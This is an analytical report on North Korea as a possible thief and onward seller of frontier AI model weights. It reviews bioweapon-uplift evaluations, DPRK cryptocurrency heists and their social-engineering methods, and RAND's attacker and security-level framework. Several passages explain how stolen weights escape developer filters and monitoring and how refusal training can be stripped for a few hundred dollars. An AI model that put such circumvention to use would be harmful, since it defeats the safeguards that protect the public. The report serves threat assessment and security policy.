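# North Korea as a possible thief, seller and supplier of frontier AI model weights

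## The question: can one state be both the skilled thief and the reckless supplier?

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), is a one-party state that has been under United Nations sanctions over its nuclear weapons since 2006. Its government earns foreign currency in ways few others attempt. Its hackers have taken billions of dollars from banks and cryptocurrency companies, its arms traders sold ballistic missiles to governments in the Middle East and South Asia, and its engineers helped Syria build a nuclear reactor.

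Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build AI systems that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They keep their most capable systems on computers they control and limit what customers can do with them. A thief who copied such a system could run it outside the company's control. North Korea is a worry because it has both skilled hackers and a history of selling weapons technology that most states keep to themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of this kind, by North Korea or anyone else, as of December 2025. The worry is an inference from North Korea's behavior in other trades.

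### What a thief would take

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large collection of numbers and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the numbers over weeks or months, using a great deal of computing, until the output becomes useful. The finished numbers are the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. It defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, so the label shifts to newer models as they appear.

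Weights are data, and anyone with access can copy them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, says that having the weights is functionally the same as having trained the model. RAND researchers quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) are more cautious, saying that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief would still need chips and people who know how to run the model on them.

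Most of the safeguards that limit what a user can get from a model are lost when its weights are stolen. Developers use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and they monitor accounts for suspicious use, but both run on the developer's own servers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, but a thief can undo it. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

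In June 2026, Anthropic released two products with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 goes only to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra filters that detect requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and send them to a weaker model. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

The developer also has no record of what users do with a model on private hardware, so it can't notice someone working towards a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises this concern about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Stolen weights would carry similar risks, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

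### What an unsafeguarded model adds

The harm from a theft depends on how much a model without safeguards would help someone who wants to kill very large numbers of people. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different people on different tasks.

Anthropic measures its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-class experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for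 earlier models, and wrote that unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the successor, Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

The strongest single piece of evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

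Those plans existed only on paper. In a separate test, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model helped least with acquiring materials and with production. Reviewers also found that it gave over-optimistic plans and invented data, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

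The best evidence on AI help with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

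Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any one AI model.

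This result is reassuring about beginners in 2025, but it is less conclusive than it seems. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models used in the trial are also more than a year old, and Mythos 5 is much stronger than any of them.

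The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because Anthropic's testers reported that the model gave more help to users with more expertise, and the trial tested people who had almost none. If that pattern holds, a stolen model would give little help to an amateur working alone and considerably more to an organised group with money and trained biologists.

Any probability of mass death derived from this is guesswork. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which sets out a method for estimating the risk, starts from the fact that experts disagree, especially about lone attackers. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that open-weight models capable of real help with bioweapons would raise the chance of a COVID-19-scale pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1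 percentage points a year. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists exist. When a commenter objected that terrorists rarely try to maximise damage even with the simple means they already have, Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of terrorists who do so substantially reduces the risk.

### The gap between thieves and killers

One argument for worrying less about theft is that the actors able to steal frontier weights are different from those who would use them for mass killing. This difference can be called the gap.

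States skilled enough to steal weights have a great deal to lose. A government that caused a pandemic would risk retaliation, and the disease might well spread to its own people. Dave Banerjee, in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks states are unlikely even to publish stolen weights because of the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. The developer could recognise its own model, for instance if it had trained in a response that appears only after a secret phrase.

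Groups that want mass deaths lack the skill to steal frontier model weights. A frontier developer is a much harder target than the places terrorists usually attack, and a group with enough talented hackers to steal from one would be unusual.

The nearest published statement of the gap is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They find theft by a rival superpower concerning, but think the public release of weights that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat, because terrorists, who are "far more likely to create bioweapons", could then get them. On this view, the danger of a theft depends heavily on where the weights end up.

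Banerjee worries more about states than about less capable hackers, and *Certified Safe* places the largest risks with well-resourced actors such as foreign governments. Both consider military and strategic uses as well as terrorism, so their concern about state theft can hold even if skilled thieves are unlikely to be reckless suppliers.

Each half of the claim also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic thinks raw frontier capabilities could speed these up. Having such a programme is not the same as using it on a city, but it makes states look less like careful custodians. Skilled theft is also not limited to states. Ladish points to Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, many apparently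 teenagers, who stole data from Nvidia in 2022, largely by tricking people. But nothing suggests that Lapsus$ wanted to kill anyone.

A more serious weakness is that the gap, even if it is real, protects people only as long as the thief keeps what it steals. A state that doesn't want to cause a pandemic could still sell the weights to someone who does want to, or lose control of them. This risk, called onward transfer, is the reason to consider North Korea.

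Writers on AI security mention North Korea mostly as a thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites North Korean operatives as evidence that ordinary background checks may not keep state-backed infiltrators out of AI companies. The security company Recorded Future complains in a 2026 blog post, *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, that the AI policy debate focuses on the United States and China and overlooks the one state that lives off cybercrime. It fears that better AI would let North Korea's hackers steal more money, which would pay for more missiles. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, place North Korea in a network with China, Russia and Iran that already exchanges military knowledge, but they discuss that network as a driver of arms races. None of them connects the theft of weights to their sale to terrorists. The argument that North Korea could be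 both the skilled thief and the reckless supplier seems to have no standard version in print.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. North Korea's hackers can steal the weights of a frontier model.
2. North Korea's leaders would choose to go after them.
3. North Korea could run the stolen model itself or find someone willing to pay for it.
4. North Korea would pass the weights on, whether by sale, barter, gift or leak.
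5. The people who received them would include some who want to kill on a mass scale and would use the model to do it.

The conclusion needs all five. If North Korea can steal weights but never sells them, the gap stays open. If it sells them only to governments that guard them as closely as it would, the gap stays open too, unless one of those governments passes them on. The conclusion can never be more probable than the least probable premise, and it is usually a good deal less probable than that, because the chances multiply:

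$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Here each $p$ is the probability of one premise given that the earlier ones hold. If each $p$ were 80%, the chance that all five premises hold would be about 33%. If each were 50%, it would be about 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, but five steps can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all hold.

Multiplying separate estimates of each premise can also give too low a figure, because the premises are not independent. A government desperate enough for money to steal weights might also be desperate enough to sell them to bad customers. Even a small probability can matter when the possible harm is millions of deaths. Kempkey and colleagues treat catastrophic terrorism in a similar way, as the rate of attempts times their success rate times their severity, so a low value for any one factor lowers the product.

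### Who the hackers are

Most of the North Korean hacking that outsiders have traced leads back to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency that Pyongyang formed in 2009 from several older spying and special-operations offices. The bureau does not publish the names of its units, so the names in the news come from the people who track them. The security company Novetta and its partners coined "Lazarus" in 2016 for the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and journalists now use it for nearly all North Korean state hacking. "TraderTraitor" is the FBI's name for the activity behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts, and it first referred to a set of fake trading apps that carried malware. The Russian firm Kaspersky named "Kimsuky" in 2013. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* recounts that the US Treasury sanctioned that group in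 2023 as a government-controlled espionage operation. South Korean researchers use "Andariel" for a unit that steals military and nuclear secrets and has used ransomware to fund itself. These labels overlap, and two companies may use different names for the same people. A report that blames "Lazarus" for a theft may therefore be reliable about the country without showing which office ordered the operation, or whether the people who rob cryptocurrency exchanges are the ones the bureau would send after an AI company.

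## Theft for revenue: the bank and cryptocurrency heists

Most of these thefts are meant to raise money for the government, whichever office orders them. Revenue-driven state theft is theft that a government orders, staffs and profits from, and it differs from espionage mainly in how it ends. A spy who breaks into a missile manufacturer copies files and hopes the company never notices. Thieves who take money can't stay hidden for long, because the victim sees a balance fall, so they plan the operation around one fast withdrawal.

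North Korea's hackers steal for the state, while ordinary criminals keep the money and have to fear the police where they live. The hackers will not be arrested by their own police for robbing a foreign company, and they lose little more than time if an attempt fails, so a team can spend months on one target. In Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), Kaja Ciglic, who works on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, calls North Korea's operations a "state-directed criminal enterprise".

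North Korean spies and thieves use the same tricks, whether or not they are the same people. They pose as recruiters, offer someone an attractive job and send files that carry malware. In 2025 the security company ESET found this approach used against three defence companies in central and south-eastern Europe, some of which work on drones. In August 2026 another security company, Check Point, found fake job offers aimed mostly at the defence sector, combined with a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Both companies blamed Lazarus.

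### From a central bank to cryptocurrency

The first very large theft was from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. According to Fakti.bg's *How North Korea Built an Army of Hackers*, the hackers got in through a phishing message and sent fraudulent transfer orders worth nearly $1 billion. A misspelled word in one order raised an alarm that stopped most of the payments, but the hackers still got $81 million. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the theft. They alleged in their complaint that the hackers first emailed the bank about a year before the theft, posing as a job applicant.

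A stolen bank transfer passes through several institutions, and staff at any of them can question it or try to call it back. Cryptocurrency transfers avoid most of these checks. Balances sit on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and anyone who controls a wallet's secret key can send what is in it. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment once the network has recorded it. Exchanges, where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency, hold billions of dollars in a small number of wallets. They keep some of the money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can make withdrawals, and the rest in cold wallets, which are meant to be much harder to reach.

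The Ronin theft in March 2022 showed how much this change was worth. Ronin was a bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains, used mainly by players of the video game *Axie Infinity*. The FBI put the loss at about $620 million and blamed Lazarus. CryptoRank also lists the June 2022 theft from Horizon, another bridge, among those the FBI attributes to the group.

The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers* (2026) lists Atomic Wallet, Alphapo, CoinsPaid and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin among the victims that the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor. DMM Bitcoin lost 48.2 billion yen (about $308 million at the time), according to *Alert*, a joint notice from Japan's police (NPA) and two American agencies, the FBI and DC3.

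The DMM Bitcoin theft illustrates the usual method. Particle News reports that in March 2024 a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn approached an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM Bitcoin's wallet software. The employee ran what looked like a job test, and this gave the hackers his access to Ginco's systems. They later altered a legitimate DMM Bitcoin transaction to send the money to themselves, so the theft did not depend on a mistake by DMM Bitcoin's own staff. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had earlier warned that the group targets the cryptocurrency industry's suppliers as well as the industry itself, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

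In *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024), the FBI warned that North Korean hackers tailored their deceptions to individual employees and often fooled even people with advanced technical knowledge.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, the Dubai-based exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor within days. The money came from a cold wallet that required several managers to approve each payment.

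The hackers got around this by going through a supplier, as they had at DMM Bitcoin. Bybit's managers approved payments using software from a company called Safe. According to Safe's account of its investigation with the security company Mandiant, the hackers took over a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, after it ran a software project containing malware. They used his access to enter Safe's cloud systems, spent the next two weeks there and, on 19 February, changed the page where Bybit's managers approved payments.

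Two days later the managers approved a transaction that looked on screen like a routine transfer from the cold wallet but gave the hackers control of the wallet. They emptied it and removed their changes from Safe's page within minutes.

The public timeline covers 17 days, from the hacking of the laptop to the theft, which is short for such a large sum. It omits the time the hackers spent choosing Safe, finding the right developer and learning how Bybit moved its money. They must have done much of that work beforehand, because they designed the altered page to affect Bybit but not Safe's other customers.

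### The thefts of 2026

Three large thefts came before the Binance theft in 2026. Hackers with alleged North Korean links took $290 million from Drift, a trading platform, using fake companies and people who played roles in them (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). In April, KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency company, lost close to $300 million in a theft that the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor.

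On 24 September the exchange Bitget lost about $390 million. Its chief executive, Gracy Chen, told customers that the hackers had broken into a system that processes wallet transactions and made their withdrawals look legitimate. *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they did not need to steal the private keys. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft of the year up to that point, but five weeks later Binance lost about 16 times as much.

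### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit. Most public information about how the hackers prepared comes from a report that Binance published five days later, while its investigation was still open. Binance had some reason to exaggerate their skill in that report, because it had just lost so much money.

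In June, according to the report, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of a common software installer. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the hackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they tried a different engineer. His profile on a job site mentioned his experience at Binance, and a supposed project director contacted him through the site. He interviewed first with someone from human resources and then with the chief executive of a fictitious company. After a live video screening, the interviewers asked him to download some code as a skills test, and he did so on his work computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

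The hackers then waited until 20 October, when they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the engineer they had first reached in June, and his computer held a credential for installing software on Binance's servers. On 29 October the hackers used that credential to reach the service that approves payments from Binance's wallets, and through it they gained partial control of one wallet.

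The final stage was much faster. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, thinks the hackers began preparing their own wallets about 36 hours before the theft and tested their code on a small scale a few hours before it. They began the theft with five wallets holding a currency called XRP, which they drained to the minimum balance in four minutes. Fifteen minutes after the first withdrawal, they were taking 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion.

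Binance noticed the early transfers but could not stop the later ones. According to Greig, it had to work out how to revoke the hackers' access while the theft was under way. *Shifting Crypto Fund Management Risks After Binance Hack* (Oza, Araneo and Rothschild, 2026) reports that full containment took nearly four hours. Other companies helped freeze almost $3 billion of the stolen funds within a day, but Binance had recovered only $27.8 million by early December.

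Binance had plenty of warning. In August 2025 its chief security officer, Jimmy Su, called North Korean hackers the biggest threat to cryptocurrency companies and said that Binance rejected suspicious job applications every day, according to ITC.ua's *North Korean hackers are trying to get a job at Binance*. During 2026 Binance stopped 57 North Korean attempts to get in. On those numbers fewer than one attempt in fifty led to the theft, but a low success rate is enough for a team that can keep trying.

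Accounts differed on how much skill the break-in took. Binance called the malware "zero-day", a term that normally describes an attack on a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann rejected the label. He thought someone had talked two employees into running malware that the security software missed. Tyler Reguly, of the security company Fortra, pointed to weak limits on what staff could download and run on company laptops. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, found some details embarrassing, but he also described a campaign against hundreds of employees that may have lasted more than a year.

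Both views can be right. The hackers got in with a familiar trick that tighter rules on company laptops might well have stopped. Their work over the following weeks was more impressive, because they had to find out which engineers mattered, reach them through a colleague and understand an unfamiliar payment system well enough to empty it in one evening.

### How investigators attribute a theft

North Korea denies the thefts. Kim Yo Jong, a senior official and the sister of leader Kim Jong Un, called the Binance accusation "absurd" and said that her government opposes malicious acts in cyberspace. Outsiders cannot inspect the office where the hackers work, so investigators rely on several kinds of indirect evidence to attribute the thefts.

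The most distinctive kind of evidence is the money trail. Blockchains are public, so anyone can follow stolen funds from wallet to wallet, even without knowing who owns the wallets. If money from a new theft reaches wallets that also handled money from an older one, the two thefts are probably connected. Computer Crime Research Center's *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole Over $350 Million* (2026) reports that two tracing companies, Elliptic and TRM Labs, separately linked the Bitget money to wallets from the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts.

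Investigators also compare malware, internet addresses and working habits. Greig (2026) reports in *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform* that Bitget blamed North Korea based on internet addresses, behaviour and transaction patterns. Governments may also hold unpublished evidence, such as intercepted messages.

Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, thinks TraderTraitor passes stolen money to Chinese launderers almost immediately. He told Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, that people who believe they are watching North Korea move the money are often watching the launderers. If so, a wallet that connects two thefts might only show that the thieves used the same launderer, who can have other customers.

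Official statements mostly give conclusions, with little of the evidence behind them. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and lists about fifty wallet addresses, but it doesn't explain how the FBI reached that conclusion. Some of the evidence on the Binance theft may come out in court, because on 23 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a civil case to seize more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency linked to that theft.

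The evidence that North Korea was responsible is strongest for the largest thefts. The FBI has blamed it for the thefts from Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance, and private companies independently traced the money in several of these cases. The attribution of the Bitget theft rests on the judgement of the victim and two tracing companies. Many smaller thefts are attributed to North Korea on one company's judgement that the attack looks North Korean. A mistake about any of those would hardly change the estimated total stolen, since a few thefts account for most of the money.

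### Why the totals differ

Chainalysis, another tracing company, publishes the most widely quoted figures. It attributes $660.5 million of thefts to North Korea in 2023, $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. By its count, North Korea accounts for almost 90% of what hackers stole from cryptocurrency companies in 2026, up from 61% in 2024. Its total from 2021 to 2026 is more than $13 billion, and Binance makes up nearly half of that.

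Chainalysis also reports that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but the Binance theft probably explains nearly all of the increase. The 47 thefts in 2024 averaged about $29 million, less than in 2021. For 2026, Computer Crime Research Center gives an industry estimate of $1.04 billion up to September. Adding Binance brings the year's total to about $7.4 billion, and an average of $185 million would then imply about 40 thefts. The other 39 would average about $27 million. The calculation is rough because it mixes two counts, but it suggests that the typical theft has barely grown while the largest ones have become much larger.

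The Computer Crime Research Center puts the 2025 total at $1.68 billion, about $340 million below Chainalysis's. Both totals include about $1.5 billion from the Bybit theft. Without it, Chainalysis's total would be roughly $500 million and the Center's less than $200 million, so the two estimates differ widely on the remaining thefts.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of states that has reported on North Korean sanctions breaches since a UN panel of experts ended in 2024, also gives lower totals than the tracing companies. It estimated thefts in the first nine months of 2025 at no less than $1.65 billion, while Elliptic's figure in early October was already above $2 billion.

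The gaps have several causes. The FBI rarely issues a statement about a small theft, so each organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough to attribute one to North Korea. Some count thefts from wealthy individuals, who often keep quiet about their losses, while others count mainly attacks on companies. CertiK, which mainly checks cryptocurrency code for flaws, also sees different incidents from a company that traces money for the police. Cryptocurrency prices move quickly, so the value of a theft depends on when it is measured. First reports are also often wrong. The estimate of Bitget's loss rose from $351.6 million to about $390 million as investigators found more transfers.

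These totals count what the hackers took. North Korea must have ended up with less, because victims and their partners freeze some of the money and launderers take a share of the rest.

### What the money is worth to North Korea

Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's hacking empire is the product of decades of elite training*, which summarises a CNN report, puts the Binance loot at roughly one-fifth of North Korea's gross national income, the total its people and companies earn in a year. That implies a national income of a little over $30 billion. Nearly half the loot was frozen within a day, so the part North Korea could hope to use is closer to a tenth of national income, before launderers take their share.

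The comparison depends on a weak estimate of the economy. North Korea publishes no usable accounts, so South Korea's central bank estimates the North's output from outside information. It values much of that output at South Korean prices, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to what the government can buy abroad. For a state under sanctions, foreign currency is probably more useful than its share of national income suggests, because it buys imports that domestic money can't.

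A UN panel of experts estimated in 2024 that cyber operations bring in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. Another widely quoted figure is that they fund 40% of its weapons of mass destruction programmes. UNIAN's *Північна Корея створила найпотужнішу армію хакерів у світі*, a Ukrainian summary of the same CNN report, gives both. The panel got these numbers from member governments and did not show how they were calculated. They also can't hold for every year. On Chainalysis's figures, thefts tripled between 2023 and 2025, so cyber operations could have stayed at half of North Korea's foreign income only if its other foreign income had tripled too.

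Estimates of weapons spending are no firmer. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a disarmament group, put North Korea's nuclear spending at about $630 million in 2024. The group assumed both the share of national income that goes to the armed forces and the share of military spending that goes to nuclear weapons. If its figure is right, the unfrozen part of the Binance loot would cover about five years of nuclear spending at that rate.

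Governments and analysts agree that stolen money helps pay for North Korea's weapons. This is very likely true, because the same government controls the hackers and the missile programme, and the missile programme needs foreign parts. But the stolen money mixes with other income, so even a perfect record of the thefts would not show how many missiles North Korea would have built without them. The figures do suggest that theft has become one of the government's main sources of foreign income, and that its hackers can steal more in one night than in the previous few years.

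### Skill, patience and numbers

The hackers' most consistent skill is deceiving people. At Bangladesh Bank and Binance they got in by persuading an employee to open or run something, and they reached DMM Bitcoin and Bybit through an employee of a supplier. Once inside, they are also good at finding the few people whose access matters, studying how a company approves payments and hiding their tracks. At Binance they used a tool that destroyed evidence as they went, according to its chief executive, Richard Teng.

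The hackers are patient, but the time they take varies widely. About a year passed between the first emails to Bangladesh Bank and the theft. The DMM Bitcoin theft took about two months, the Binance theft took nearly five if the June break-in counts as the start, and the Bybit theft took 17 days, based on the public record. They take as long as a target requires, and they return to companies that have already caught them once.

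The size of the teams is much harder to establish. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a system that picks out children with a talent for mathematics, sends about 100 of the best computer science students to military universities each year and trains a smaller group in China or Russia. Some of them join Bureau 121, a cyberwarfare unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Estimates of the whole hacking force in 2019 ranged from 1,800 to 7,000 people, but they are now several years old and include spies and saboteurs as well as thieves.

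Nobody outside North Korea knows how many people worked on the Binance operation. The fake interviews featured a project director, someone from human resources and a chief executive, but one person could have played more than one role. Chainalysis counted 47 thefts in 2024, about one every eight days. If a large theft takes months to prepare, several teams must be working at once.

Judging the hackers by their successful thefts also makes them look more capable than they are, because companies rarely publicise the attempts they stop. Binance's count of 57 is unusual for being public. Without similar numbers from other victims, it is impossible to say how often a well-defended company keeps the hackers out. All the large victims since 2016 have also been cryptocurrency businesses, which hold large sums that a thief can move in minutes. The hackers had to stay hidden only until the withdrawal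 began.

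## Could the same hackers take a frontier model's weights?

No theft of weights is known, so the best way to test the first premise is to compare North Korea's hackers with the defences they would face. The usual standard for this comparison comes from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at AI companies, and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets.

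### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND groups attacks into classes by the people, time and money behind them. A state that can run a class 4 operation also runs many smaller ones.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
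| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

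Insiders, such as a researcher who turns against the company, have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but RAND puts them in class 3 because their existing access makes them about as expensive to defend against as a gang. Operations in classes 4 and 5 also have the resources of a state, such as legal protection for the hackers and the ability to intercept communications. About a dozen of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states.

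Each class has a matching security level. A company at SL3 should be able to stop class 3 operations, but it can't count on stopping class 4 ones. A company can raise its level by keeping its weights on fewer systems, monitoring those systems closely, giving fewer employees access and watching for insider threats. Stopping the most capable attackers would take more drastic measures, such as fully isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet protect an internet-connected model from those attackers, and that the missing defences might take about five years to develop.

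The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about classes 4 and 5, so the scale is least reliable for states.

### Where North Korea fits

North Korea's hacking budget and workforce suggest that it falls short of class 5, although RAND lists it alongside the United States and China when illustrating how much the best-resourced states invest in hacking. According to the figure RAND cites, North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million a year. A single class 5 operation can cost $1 billion and would need 1,000 people from a hacking force that outsiders estimated at 1,800 to 7,000 in 2019. Nothing in the thefts so far suggests that North Korea has class 5 expertise, which is years ahead of public knowledge.

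Class 4 better fits the elite units behind the largest thefts. Its budget of $10 million is less than 0.2% of what the hackers took from Binance, and its 100 people would be about 6% of even the smallest estimate of the force. Their government can let them work on one target for a year. They can also get hold of software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that a North Korean group had used one in Google's Chrome browser to attack the cryptocurrency industry.

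This placement depends more on North Korea's resources than on what its hackers have demonstrated. A class 3 operation of ten skilled people working for several months could plausibly have carried out the Binance theft. North Korea also lacks some of the advantages RAND attributes to class 4 attackers. It has no embassy in Washington and little control over the networks that carry other countries' communications, so it would struggle to recruit an employee in person or tap a company's lines. The lower end of class 4 seems right for a target the leadership cares about, and class 3 or below for most other operations.

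The average operator is much weaker. Thousands of North Koreans take remote IT jobs abroad under false identities, mostly for the pay, which they send home. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), an analysis for the login-software company Okta, describes them as less technically sophisticated than the country's espionage and ransomware units. One of them working alone from outside an AI company would probably be in class 2. If the company hired that person, they would become an insider and move into class 3 with the same skills. At a company with weak internal controls, a mediocre programmer on staff could get closer to the weights than a skilled hacker outside.

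### How well the labs are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reports that the concern was mainly about China but extended to other state-backed hackers. If the rating is right, both companies' defences are suited to weaker attackers than North Korea's best hackers.

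Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts both companies below SL3. The difference between being at SL3 and just below it matters because a company below SL3 may be unable to stop a skilled criminal gang or a determined insider, let alone a state.

The rating warrants caution because its sources are anonymous. RAND also did not design its levels as a standard for certifying companies, so two assessors could rate the same company differently. The Greek business site Newmoney points out in its summary of the *Financial Times* report that the rating estimates how well the companies could resist an attack. The rating is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

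According to Newmoney, Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security practices, thinks their protection falls well short of what is needed to stop a sophisticated state attack, despite years of warnings. Neither company disputed the rating in its reply, according to Newsit, a Greek news site. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and called protecting the strongest models a national security matter that needs government help. OpenAI said that security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some using AI. According to Mehta, Anthropic had already admitted gaps against state hackers and insiders in a risk report in August.

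Both companies have reasons to improve their security and reasons to delay. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired people from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies. But limiting staff access more tightly, checking suppliers more closely and using computers with no outside connection all cost money and slow research, and the companies are racing each other.

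In September 2026 three outside researchers reportedly got into OpenAI's code repository but did not reach its weights. Code and weights need different protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, explains that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while its research methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. This makes the methods easier to steal, but they are less useful to a thief who lacks the computing power and engineers to train a model from them. North Korea would have more use for a finished model.

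RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in class 3, so if a company is rated below SL3, terrorists might also be able to steal its weights themselves, without North Korea's involvement. However, RAND scores each class by whichever member is best at a given method, and terrorists are probably far from the best hackers in class 3, so a criminal gang may be able to break into an AI company that no terrorist group could.

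### Stealing secrets

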